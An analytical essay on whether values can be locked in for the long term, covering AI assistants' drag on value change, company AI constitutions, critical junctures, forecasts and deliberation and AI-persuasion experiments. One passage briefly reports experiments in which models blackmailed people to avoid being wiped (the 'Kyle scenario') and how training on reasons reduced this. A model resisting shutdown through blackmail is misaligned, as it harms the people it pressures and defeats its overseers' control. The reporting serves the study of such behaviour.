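After a shock, a strong assistant with an outdated picture of its user greatly delays the user's values from catching up, but one that learns quickly does much less harm. Tomašev and colleagues describe people with strong, slow-learning assistants as trapped after a large shock, which seems accurate for the 120 steps that their simulation ran afterwards. But they also prove that every shock fades in the basic model, so the assistant lengthens the half-life of old values without making them permanent. The delay could still matter if the world's values became locked in while people were catching up.

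The drag could spread to institutions, which respond to what people think. In one extension, conditions depend partly on the population's values, so people who change slowly also slow changes in the laws and customs they are adapting to. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants could reduce their influence when users fall behind. An assistant would then need to tell which values suit the new conditions, a problem they leave open.

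The model also treats those conditions as the right guide to what people should value. The researchers acknowledge that if a society were becoming crueller to animals, an assistant that kept reminding people of their old views would do some good. They didn't estimate the speeds from data on people, and a time step has no fixed length in years. Nobody is born or dies in the simulations either, so they provide little evidence about change over centuries.

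Another extension, in which the company that makes the assistants also trains them towards a fixed set of values, $C$, does produce a lasting effect. The pull towards $C$ never fades, and users settle somewhere between $C$ and the values that suit their own circumstances. If the assistant's influence, its learning speed and the company's pull are all 0.1, with $w$ still at 0.05, users settle exactly halfway. The effect disappears if the company abandons $C$, so how long it lasts depends on who can revise the company's values.

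### Company constitutions

Documents such as Claude's constitution are founding commitments of a sort. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers wrote about training models with a list of principles. The version of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is a much fuller document, which sets out principles and describes traits such as honesty and care. This history is too short to show how long such documents last, but a company can rewrite one far more easily than a country can amend its constitution.

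The public can also help choose a model's principles. Tomašev and colleagues describe an experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, which drew them from public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. But a company can still choose its own principles unless a law or contract requires it to use the public's.

People writing a constitution for an AI system, like those writing a national one, must choose between rules and judgment. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Anthropic's constitution contrasts clear rules, which are predictable and easy to check, with judgment, which copes better with new situations. The experiments on blackmail give some support to judgment, since explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked much better than only demonstrating it. But a model that understands the reasons for a rule might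 also decide that the rule is wrong, so the founders would find it harder to predict what the model will do in 500 years.

For now, Anthropic trains Claude to leave such decisions to people. In the experiments with ethical reasons, the best results came from examples written under an instruction to object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. After the advice training, a model in the Kyle scenario accepted being wiped because the company's new leaders had a right to change its direction.

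A model like this is poorly suited to making its founders' values permanent. If Anthropic's leaders trained it to protect fish and their successors changed the policy, it might argue with them, but it would then help carry out the change. The successors could therefore correct a mistake, but they could also abandon a good value. Whoever the model accepts as being in charge has this freedom, and that may be a company's executives rather than the public.

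## Forecasts and arguments about whether this period is unusually open

A company's next leaders could retrain a model that protects fish, but the protection only has to last until long-run outcomes settle, if they ever do. How much of its effect survives until then depends heavily on when that happens. If the effect had a half-life of a century, 87% would remain after twenty years and about 0.1% in the year 3000.

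The best time to act would be a plastic period, when small efforts can shift outcomes that later become hard to change. The later difficulty matters because otherwise somebody else will probably shift the outcomes again.

### Molten glass

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only while it is hot. He calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity" and gives ancient China as an example, in a passage Schliesser quotes. From about the sixth to the third century BC, Confucians, Daoists, Legalists and others competed for influence, in what historians call the Hundred Schools of Thought. By the Song dynasty, which began in 960, China's philosophical culture had become much harder to change. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a similar period of competition.

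Confucianism kept its official status in China for about two thousand years. Han emperors began to favour Confucian learning in the second century BC, and candidates for government posts had to study the Confucian classics until 1905. But the rigidity was not complete. During that period, Buddhism arrived from India and won a huge following, and Song Confucians revised their own doctrines partly in response.

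Schliesser complains that MacAskill never says how to measure plasticity, and that MacAskill elsewhere describes the modern world as having a single global culture, which seems to conflict with the idea that the present is unusually plastic. The Hundred Schools of Thought flourished while several states were fighting over China and no emperor could impose a doctrine. Schliesser concludes that people who value openness should study the institutions that prevent empire, and that MacAskill pays too much attention to technology instead.

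The Hundred Schools period supports this criticism, because conquest did more than any invention to end it. The state of Qin defeated its last rival in 221 BC and, according to tradition, burned the other schools' books eight years later. Schliesser also objects that permanent AI-run institutions would depend on a utopian agreement among the great powers. The same history weakens that objection, because Qin didn't need its rivals' agreement.

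### Critical junctures

Political scientists have a more precise version of this idea, called a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect some later outcome. The usual economic and political constraints loosen, so leaders have more options, and their choices make the alternatives harder to reach afterward.

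Under this definition, a period is open only with respect to a particular institution. Germany passed an animal protection law in November 1933, the year Hitler destroyed its democracy. The law stayed in force in West Germany until 1972, through a lost war, an occupation and a new constitution. Those years were apparently not open for Germany's animal protection law, even though they were extremely open for the German state.

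A period can also be open for some people and not for others, which is why Capoccia and Kelemen concentrate on powerful decision-makers. Paris adopted a rule of driving on the right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe, but ordinary drivers had little say. A campaigner with no access to powerful decision-makers may find it no easier to change things in an open period than in a closed one.

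They suggest scoring a juncture by how much it changed the odds and how long its influence lasted:

$$\frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - \ln P_1} \times \ln\frac{T_1}{T_0}$$

Here $P_0$ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, $P_1$ is its probability afterwards, $T_0$ is the length of the juncture, and $T_1$ is the time from its end to the outcome. Suppose ten years of upheaval raise the chance of some outcome from 10% to 60%. The score is 0.76 if the outcome comes a century later and 3.8 if it comes a million years later.

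The formula is only an aid to thinking. Its logarithm keeps events in the distant past from getting the highest scores when their effects were small. The logarithm suits historians better than longtermists, because making the influence last 10,000 times as long multiplies the score by only five but could multiply the total value of a lasting improvement by 10,000.

Scholars usually identify critical junctures afterwards, which is the main weakness of the concept. On the morning of 11 September 2001, the political scientist Sidney Tarrow told a colleague that the world had changed that day. By the time he wrote *The World Changed Today!* (Tarrow 2017), he thought nobody could recognise a critical juncture when it happens, because its lasting effects depend on small later steps. After the attacks, for example, the use of secret evidence spread from national security cases into ordinary criminal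 justice.

Even decades may not be enough time to judge how a reform turned out. Boas (2017), in *Potential Mistakes, Plausible Options*, discusses a classic study of how eight Latin American countries brought workers into politics. The study appeared about seventy years, on average, after the reforms began. Boas thinks a similar study in the 1940s or 1950s would have fundamentally misjudged the outcome in most of the countries.

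Looking for open periods by working backwards from big changes also misses times when institutions were in doubt but survived. Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman, in *Experiments About Institutions*, propose looking instead for deep uncertainty about future institutions, which people can detect at the time. Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, trained a classifier based on a large language model to find such uncertainty in the archive of *The Times* of London. Their index signalled the First World War earlier than established measures of risk did. It also suggests that institutional uncertainty in the United States and Britain is now as high as in the early 1940s.

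This is evidence that people currently see many possible futures for their institutions, but not that a small effort could determine which one they get. Nor does it show that the result would be hard to change later.

### The slowdown argument

The positive case for expecting today's openness to end has three steps:

1. Values and institutions change largely because technology, economies and populations change.
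2. Advanced AI will make all three change very fast for a while, and then they will slow down.
3. Values and institutions will therefore also change slowly afterwards, so whatever is in place at the slowdown will last.

The first step is partly true. Richer countries tend to share some values, and industrial economies have changed how people live and whom they depend on. But technology and living standards improved very slowly between the years 1 and 1000, yet most of Europe became Christian and Islam spread from Arabia to Spain and Central Asia. Conquest and persuasion can therefore transform a society's values with little new technology. In the surveys that Strimling and colleagues analysed, opinion also tended to follow the balance of arguments, and people can keep discussing those arguments after growth stops.

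*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the case for very fast change. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI can replace human researchers, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in under ten years. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened at that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

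If growth has physical limits, it must eventually slow. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, calculates that growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce $10^{19}$ times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Schliesser doesn't see why the value people get from each atom couldn't keep rising. Even if it can't, the limit is far away. On the same figures, an economy growing by 20% a year would take about 850 years to reach one present-day world economy per atom.

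A slowdown would come earlier only if something else ran out, such as new discoveries. Forethought expects innovation to slow as people explore more of what is possible, and to end at technological maturity. But nobody knows how much is left to discover. Population might not stabilize early either, because people could copy digital minds quickly and keep settling new galaxies for billions of years.

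The last step is the weakest, because change could slow without stopping. Other causes of change would remain, as they would under regimes that abolish only death. Suppose a norm has a 1% chance of ending each year, and technology, economic growth and population account for 99.9% of that risk. If all three stopped changing, the norm's half-life would rise from about 70 years to only about 70,000.

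Forethought answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette ball, which is unpredictable until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows that past turbulence doesn't rule out a stable future. But a roulette player can't influence where the ball lands, so even if the world does settle, campaigners might have nothing useful to do.

### The hinge of history

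The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". In a 2020 paper, MacAskill interprets this as the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, and concludes that this is quite unlikely. By "influential" he means able to do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of resources right away. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped humanity's whole future, but had no way of knowing this, lived at a pivotal time but wasn't influential in this sense.

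One of MacAskill's arguments is about base rates. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has about a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that chance to 10% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten million. He compares this with a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, which multiplies the odds by about three. In 2020 the case for a coming lock-in rested on informal arguments, and he thought they were more likely to be mistaken than to have identified the most important time in history.

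People also tend to overrate the importance of their own time. MacAskill gives the example of the Qin minister Li Si, who told his king that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was right that the moment was pivotal but badly wrong about who would benefit. Emperors ruled China for most of the next 2,100 years, but the Qin dynasty collapsed within fifteen years of unification.

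The present is unusual in some observable ways. Humanity lives on one planet, so a single group can still reach nearly everybody, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't continue for long by cosmic standards. MacAskill accepts that these facts greatly raise the chance that this is an influential time. But they apply equally to the next few centuries, so they don't show that people should act now instead of later.

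MacAskill's other argument is that later people will know more. An educated European in 1600 typically believed in witches and thought slavery was natural, and would have done better to save money for wiser successors than to spend it on reforms. People today may be in a similar position. At a 5% return, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous.

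Waiting makes sense only if there is still something to influence later. Suppose a fund grows one percentage point faster than the world economy, so its share of the world's wealth rises by about 1% a year. If the yearly chance that the world settles and can no longer be influenced is below about 1%, waiting is better, even before counting what people learn in the meantime. If the chance is higher, acting now is better unless later people would spend the money much more effectively.

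MacAskill also counts recruiting more altruists as investment. The argument for waiting therefore doesn't rule out all work on values, since a campaign that teaches people to care about strangers and animals may create better-informed campaigners for the next generation.

### What forecasters expect

By August 2025, MacAskill was much more confident. He wrote for Forethought that he expected events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that is over three million times an average century's share. This estimate fits poorly with his argument from base rates, but it is compatible with the idea that a pivotal generation may know too little to be influential.

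Reducing the variance by a third would shrink the typical spread of outcomes by only about 18%, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. Most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. Some of the reduction would come from human extinction or AI takeover, but MacAskill attributes most of it to other events, such as dictatorships and permanent institutions. Those events would therefore account for a reduction of more than a sixth of the total variance. The essay gives no calculation for these figures.

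Most other forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability. In these forecasts, an intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Forethought cites the forecasting site Metaculus. Notes to an interview on the Limitless Podcast give an earlier view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave longer timelines in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published.

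| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2025 | 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100 |
| MacAskill | 2025 | More than a 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years |
| Patel | July 2025 | 60% chance of AGI by 2040 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equals the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
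| Erdil | November 2026 | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029; median date of 2040 for full automation |

The table has no forecast of when values will become fixed. Even after AGI is built, that would happen only if somebody gained enough power, wanted permanence and made the technology work. If, purely for illustration, each of these had an independent 50% chance once AGI exists, then by the Metaculus figure for 2045, the chance that AGI is built by then and all three eventually follow would be under 10%.

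Patel changed position largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also expect rapid progress in AI, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. It is much harder to tell whether an AI system has governed well than to check a mathematical proof. If they are right, AI could be extremely capable in 2030 while parliaments and courts still work much as they do now. The world would then stay open for longer, and a reform won today would also have to survive for longer.

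### When openness makes influence harder

Changes that are easy to win in a turbulent period may also be easy to reverse. *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015) describes turning points that led to one short-lived regime after another instead of lock-in. Its main example is Germany between 1918 and 1949, which went from an empire to a democracy, a dictatorship, an occupation and, in West Germany, another democracy. The reformers of 1918 had an unusually good opportunity to write a new constitution, but the one they wrote lasted 14 years.

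Some of their work returned in the Basic Law of 1949, which incorporated several of the old constitution's articles on religion. Those articles are still in force. But the reformers couldn't have counted on that revival, because it depended on who won the next war.

Suppose a campaign in calm times has a 2% chance of success, and a successful reform has a 1% chance of reversal each year. In turbulent times, both chances are ten times as high. The table shows the chance that the campaign succeeds and its reform is still in place when the world settles.

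| Years until the world settles | Calm | Turbulent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

With these invented numbers, turbulence helps only if the world settles within about 24 years. The best time to act would be near the end of the upheaval, but few people are likely to recognise it when it comes.

Faster technological change could also shorten the life of reforms. For example, an improvement might have a half-life of a century in a world that settles after twenty years, the last ten of which each bring a decade's worth of change. If the improvement fades with the amount of change rather than the number of years, 47% of it survives instead of 87%. If it fades mainly because old people die and young people replace them, faster technological change matters much less, because it doesn't make people grow up any faster.

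Rapid change also makes planning harder, since, as MacAskill notes, long-term projects are easier to run in a stable world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Robert Kennedy, who took part in the discussions during the Cuban missile crisis, thought the American government would have taken a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours. A short open period might therefore give people great power over the future but too little time to use it well.

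However, waiting for calmer conditions is also risky. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some agreements, such as promises to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. If lock-in escape velocity is possible, the final chance to prevent a lasting regime could also come years before it looks permanent.

### Signs that a window is opening or closing

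Since a juncture's legacy takes decades to appear, Boas suggests checking whether change is abrupt and whether similar countries are responding differently, neither of which depends on the legacy. If several countries with similar economies began to regulate fish farming for the first time and adopted very different rules, that would suggest the outcome is still open. If they all adopted the same rule whoever was in power, the result probably wouldn't depend much on any one campaign.

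Close votes are also useful evidence, especially when a few people could have changed the result. Failed reforms are useful evidence too, but later histories tend to leave them out, so researchers should record them at the time.

Signs that this period is becoming less open would include one country or company gaining a lasting lead in computing power and weapons, armies replacing soldiers with AI systems that obey a fixed set of rules, and governments removing expiry dates from emergency powers. A slowdown in invention would also matter, but only if opinions and laws began to change more slowly too. Researchers could test for this link now by comparing how fast opinion changes in countries with growing and stagnant economies. If it changes equally fast in both, that would count against the argument that a slowdown in invention makes values harder to change.

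A period without reversals is weak evidence that values are becoming harder to change. Even if 100 similar reforms went ten years without a reversal, the yearly chance of reversal could still be high enough to make each reform very unlikely to last a few thousand years.

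## Improving how future people reflect instead of fixing their values

Someone who expects the world to settle within decades could try to fix good values in place before then, or could leave values open and improve how future people examine them. The better choice depends on how likely today's values are to be right and on what future people would do with their freedom.

### The case against fixing values, and the case for it

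Writers have described perfect societies since Plato, whose ideal rulers censor poetry and rig a lottery to decide who has children with whom. MacAskill observes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that many of these utopias now look dystopian, and that each generation was confident in ideals whose faults were obvious to its descendants. There is little reason to think people today are the exception. If a society has twenty independent moral convictions, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%.

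People can correct a mistaken value while it is open to debate, but not once it is fixed. Suppose founders have a probability $p$ of being right about how to treat fish, and later people, if free to choose, have a probability $s$ of settling on the right answer. If a right answer is worth $V$ and a wrong one costs $V$, then fixing the founders' answer and leaving the question open have expected values of

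$$(2p-1)V \quad \text{and} \quad (2s-1)V$$

so the founders should fix their answer only if $p$ is greater than $s$. If $p$ is 80% and $s$ is 90%, leaving the question open halves the risk of a permanent mistake. The founders also have to estimate $p$ themselves, and people with badly mistaken values are often very sure of them.

But later people won't always do better. If fish farmers come to control what the public hears about fish, $s$ could fall to 60%. Fixing a law that is 80% likely to be right would then be the better choice.

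Refusing to fix anything also makes it more likely that people with fewer doubts will fix their own values. Suppose zealots hold power in one generation out of ten and have a 50% chance of making their values permanent whenever they do, while moderate rulers have a 1% chance. Zealots will then establish the first permanent regime about 85% of the time. Moderates can prevent this only by stopping others from fixing values, which takes lasting rules of some kind. This doesn't mean moderates should fix their own values first, because every faction can use that argument, and if they all act on it, they will race to fix values that nobody has had time to examine.

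### Proposals that aim between the two

Several proposals would hold a few conditions constant and leave values open.

| Proposal | Held constant | Left open | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Peace and safety from catastrophe | What a good society is | Any power able to break the peace, or whoever may declare the question answered |
| Morally exploratory world | People's freedom to leave a community, and a ban on imposing one way of life | How each community lives | A community strong enough to conquer others or keep its members in |
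| Viatopia | Low risk of catastrophe, and institutions for reflection that are hard to overturn | The final destination | Whoever controls those institutions |
| Renewable pause | A short halt, such as a month without new frontier AI | Whether to extend it | Anyone whose consent an extension needs |
| AI tools for moral reasoning | The standards by which the tool judges arguments | The user's conclusions | The company that trains the tool, or users who stop consulting it |

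Ord and MacAskill have promoted the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the most flourishing society would be. Someone has to judge when the debate is over, and whoever does would have great power over the result. MacAskill no longer assumes that the period must be long, since superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking in a short time.

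In the morally exploratory world described in *What We Owe the Future*, communities live by different ideals, and the best ideals win out over time through argument and people's choices about where to live. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar "meta-utopia". But migration tests only how a community treats those who can move. Farmed fish can't leave, and a community that treats them badly might even attract newcomers with cheap fish.

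Viatopia is MacAskill's broader term for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A footnoted version of the essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), defines it more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with an even chance of such an outcome, and otherwise a future worth nothing, would just qualify. The definition therefore doesn't directly require openness, but MacAskill counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so a bad route can spoil it.

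David Mathers, in a comment on MacAskill's post, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's essay draws an analogy with a teenager who hasn't yet chosen a career but still benefits from a good education. For a society, the equivalents might include wealth, knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Most of these would also help a cruel society carry out its plans. Mathers adds that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth, which could let one group decide society's future.

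In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests starting with short periods of reflection, because long ones are hard to agree on. The country that leads in AI might pause frontier development for a month and use that time to decide whether it needs longer. A global convention could similarly write a constitution that lasts a year. If each extension were twice as long as the period before, a one-month pause with ten extensions would last about 170 years. With an 80% chance of agreement each time, the chance of agreeing to all ten extensions would be about 11%.

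One commenter, OscarD, warns that people who want fast progress may oppose even a short pause if they expect it to be extended. Another, Jacob Watts, points out that temporary constitutions that each last longer than the one before could themselves gradually lead to lock-in. Watts also doubts the comparison with rulers who use each period of power to secure a longer one, because such rulers go on wanting power, while people who pause to think may change their minds about pausing.

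Forethought also recommends AI tools for checking facts, forecasting and moral reflection, along with an independent agency to rate how well AI models improve their users' beliefs and decisions. Forethought thinks it is easier to aim for a good way of reasoning than a good set of values, because a slightly wrong method may correct itself, while a slightly wrong moral view will more likely preserve itself. But companies may not want to build AI that reasons openly about ethics, because they will probably prefer predictable, uncontroversial answers.

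### Rules of debate can decide the outcome

MacAskill wants societies to arrange their debates so that better arguments win over time. Wei Dai, another commenter, objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. On this view, nobody can design such a debate without first choosing a contested standard of good reasoning. Dai also thinks that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that morality is largely a contest for status.

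The result of even a fair vote can depend on who sets the agenda. Suppose three equally large parties must choose whether to ban fish farms, regulate them, or leave them alone.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Regulate | Leave alone |
| B | Regulate | Leave alone | Ban |
| C | Leave alone | Ban | Regulate |

Two of the three parties prefer a ban to regulation, two prefer regulation to leaving the farms alone, and two prefer leaving them alone to a ban. If parliament votes on two of the options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result without silencing anyone.

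Starting positions also matter, because the same trading rules can lead to different outcomes depending on how wealth is distributed at the start. A commenter on MacAskill's post suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harm to others, could guide society well without anyone choosing an end goal. Ord replied that a market outcome can be efficient while billions of people remain poor, and that reaching the best efficient outcome may first require a massive transfer of wealth.

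People who entrench rules for debate are fixing some values. A community that regards blasphemy as the worst crime, for example, won't consider free speech neutral. Such rules can also outlast their usefulness, because changing how a group makes decisions changes who has power in it. Forethought notes that decades of research favour other voting systems over plurality rule, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. Hardly any major institution has acted on it.

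Still, people can use some procedures to correct others. Voters with a bad electoral system can campaign for a better one, as long as they are free to criticise the system and replace the government. This is a reason to protect freedom of criticism and fair elections more strongly than other procedures, such as a particular way of counting votes.

### Two societies with the same freedoms

Imagine two societies, Northland and Southland, that have equal freedom of debate and get their information from AI advisers. At first, Northlanders think there is an 80% chance that fish feel pain, and Southlanders think there is a 20% chance. Suppose that fish do feel pain, and that two-thirds of studies find signs of it. Each study that finds signs doubles the odds people give to fish feeling pain, and each study that doesn't halves them.

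Of 30 typical studies, 20 find signs of pain and 10 don't. If the advisers report all 30, the odds rise by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, in both societies.

| | Belief in Northland | Belief in Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the studies | 80% | 20% |
| Both advisers report every study | 99.98% | 99.6% |
| Southland's adviser omits half the studies that found pain | 99.98% | 20% |
| Southland's adviser omits three-quarters of them | 99.98% | 0.8% |

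The initial difference almost disappears if both societies see all the evidence. If Southland's adviser hides enough of it, the difference lasts or grows, even though everyone there can say what they like and every study they see is genuine. The difference should close if people in Southland learn about the omissions, talk to people in Northland, or consult a competing adviser.

Honest advisers can't resolve every disagreement, however. The two societies might agree that fish feel pain but disagree about how much it matters compared with cheap food. If both views predict the same observations, more studies won't settle the question. Argument might, if the societies share some deeper principle, but moral reflection doesn't reliably lead everyone to the same conclusion. Evidence also won't move people who start out completely certain, because they give the other view odds of zero, and doubling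 zero still gives zero. And if Southland makes an irreversible decision before the studies are finished, agreement will come too late to help.

The advisers might also report every fact honestly but reason from different moral principles. If they pull their users towards those principles, like the company-trained assistants in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the difference will last for as long as they keep doing so.

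### How long conversations with AI change people

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues tested something close to this case. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that weighed consequences, then randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of them. The two groups began with similar views, and each moved towards its chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, 59% of the resulting gap between the groups in rule-based thinking remained, as did 74% of the gap in thinking about consequences.

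The participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. But the influence seemed to spread to other topics. In a second experiment, with 274 people, talking to the rule-based chatbot strengthened rule-based thinking, which was associated with less support for 10 of 11 proposed policies, although the chatbot hadn't discussed politics. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of 47 people, also found effects on moral judgments about two weeks later.

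Longer follow-ups show much more fading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's political opinions remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Five to ten months later, they contacted 2,782 of the people the AI systems and humans had tried to persuade. The AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

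About 14% of AI's effect was left after ten months. If the effect had kept fading at the rate of the first month, less than 0.02% would have been left. The studies used different AI models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

The way AI persuaded people is a problem for anyone who expects better arguments to win. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more factual claims had larger effects. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than the debaters they had coached.

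### Deliberation after a year

These persuaders were trying to win people over to a chosen conclusion. Organised deliberation is closer to what supporters of reflection have in mind, because participants hear several sides and decide for themselves. In the experiment *America in One Room*, 523 registered voters met at a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed five policy areas in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts with differing views.

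*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together after deliberating on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals. On some of these, one party's opinion moved by 40 percentage points. Ten months later, most of the movement had disappeared, and a comparison with 844 people who had only answered surveys showed no clear lasting effect on policy views.

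Other changes did last. Participants knew more about who controlled Congress, followed the election campaign more closely, and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. According to PolicyEd, the gains in civic engagement were among people who started with little interest in politics or little knowledge of it. So participants may have kept a habit of paying attention to politics even after the conclusions they reached had mostly faded.

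The effect on voting is harder to interpret. A year after the weekend, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. But the changes in policy views over the weekend explain only about a 2-point rise in the probability of supporting Biden, or 6 points among people with middling views. The participants had also agreed to attend a weekend of political debate, so they may have differed from the control group in ways the surveys didn't measure.

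*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by the same research group, describes an online version held in 2021 with 962 participants and 661 controls. An AI-assisted platform managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet people to talk and responded to uncivil language. Each group decided when it had covered a topic. Opinion changed on 66 of 72 questions about climate and energy.

A year later, participants who considered climate change important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress than those who didn't, while the control group showed almost no such link. Taking part had no strong direct effect on party preference, but the deliberation seems to have strengthened the connection between people's priorities and their votes. Participants who still thought climate change unimportant, for example, became less likely to support Democrats.

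### Using AI to prepare people for debate

Newer trials use AI to ask questions and leave the conclusions to people. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had some participants spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. They then joined three-person debates, and their groups argued better than groups that had watched an unrelated video or reflected without AI, mainly where members disagreed. The same language model guided the reflection and scored the debates, although people checked a sample of the scores. The trial ended with the debate, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

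*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports a trial in which a chatbot taught people about the limits of their knowledge and asked them to apply the idea to their own lives. Their intellectual humility scores rose by 0.19 points more than the control group's on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same two weeks later. However, participants rated their own humility, so some may have learned only how a humble person would answer.

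*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) suggests, as a possible explanation for its results, that people may forget an AI's eloquent arguments sooner than arguments they thought of themselves. If so, tools that ask questions might have more lasting effects than tools that supply answers. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging AI's influence by whether conversations with it change people's views as earlier deliberative polls did. This makes the polls the standard, although their organisers chose the topics and briefing materials.

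In the table, $d$ and $g$ measure the difference between groups in standard deviations.

| Study | Participants | Effect at the time | Last follow-up | Effect then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishkin and colleagues | 523, plus 844 controls | Parties closer on 20 of 26 proposals | About a year | Policy shifts mostly gone at 10 months; more engagement |
| *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* | 962, plus 661 controls | Change on 66 of 72 questions | A year | Climate views more closely linked to party preference |
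| Hackenburg and colleagues (AI) | 2,782 at follow-up, including those with human persuaders | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points |
| Lyu and colleagues | 124 | $d$ = 0.90 (rules) and 0.98 (consequences) | 2 weeks | $d$ = 0.53 and 0.73 |
| Mahjabin and Baten | 400 | $g$ = 0.46 | 2 weeks | $g$ = 0.41 |
| Li and colleagues | 1,173 | $d$ = 0.31 against no reflection | None | Not measured |

### From months to generations

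The longest of these follow-ups lasted about a year, whereas a thousand years is about 40 generations. None of the experiments tested whether people teach their children a habit of reflection, or whether institutions preserve it after the participants die.

Deliberation can also change a society for longer than it changes the participants' opinions. If an assembly persuades parliament to protect fish, the law may stand long after the assembly's members have gone back to their old views. The experiments might underestimate this kind of effect, because participants returned to the same friends, news and election campaigns, which would also change if a whole country deliberated. However, the organisers provided balanced materials and had no election to win, which may not be true of a government that runs its own debates.

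Deliberation could also have a lasting effect if people keep repeating it. Suppose a yearly assembly moves public opinion 10 points towards a better-informed view, and nine-tenths of the gain fades before the next one. From the second assembly on, opinion will be about 11 points above its starting level after each meeting. If the assemblies stop, only about 0.1 points of the gain will be left two years after the last one.

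### Who has a reason to keep debate open

A rule that protects debate can attract defenders from opposing sides. Supporters and opponents of fish farming may both want the chance to try again if they lose a vote, while only people who like a particular fish-farming law have a reason to defend it. *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are satisfied once their main needs and desires are met, so a rich society could move towards deeper reflection without much opposition. But satisfied people may also do little to defend reflection against a determined ruler.

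A ruling party can have a strong reason to end debate. Suppose it cares only about how often its values prevail, and expects to win a share $w$ of all future elections. If an attempt to abolish elections has a probability $a$ of success, and failure would cost the party all its influence, the attempt is worthwhile by the party's own standards whenever

$$a > w$$

A party that expects to win half of future elections would need a better-than-even chance of success to gain from trying to lock in its power. One that expects to win only 10% would accept an 11% chance. Open debate is therefore in most danger from rulers who have power now and expect to lose it fairly.

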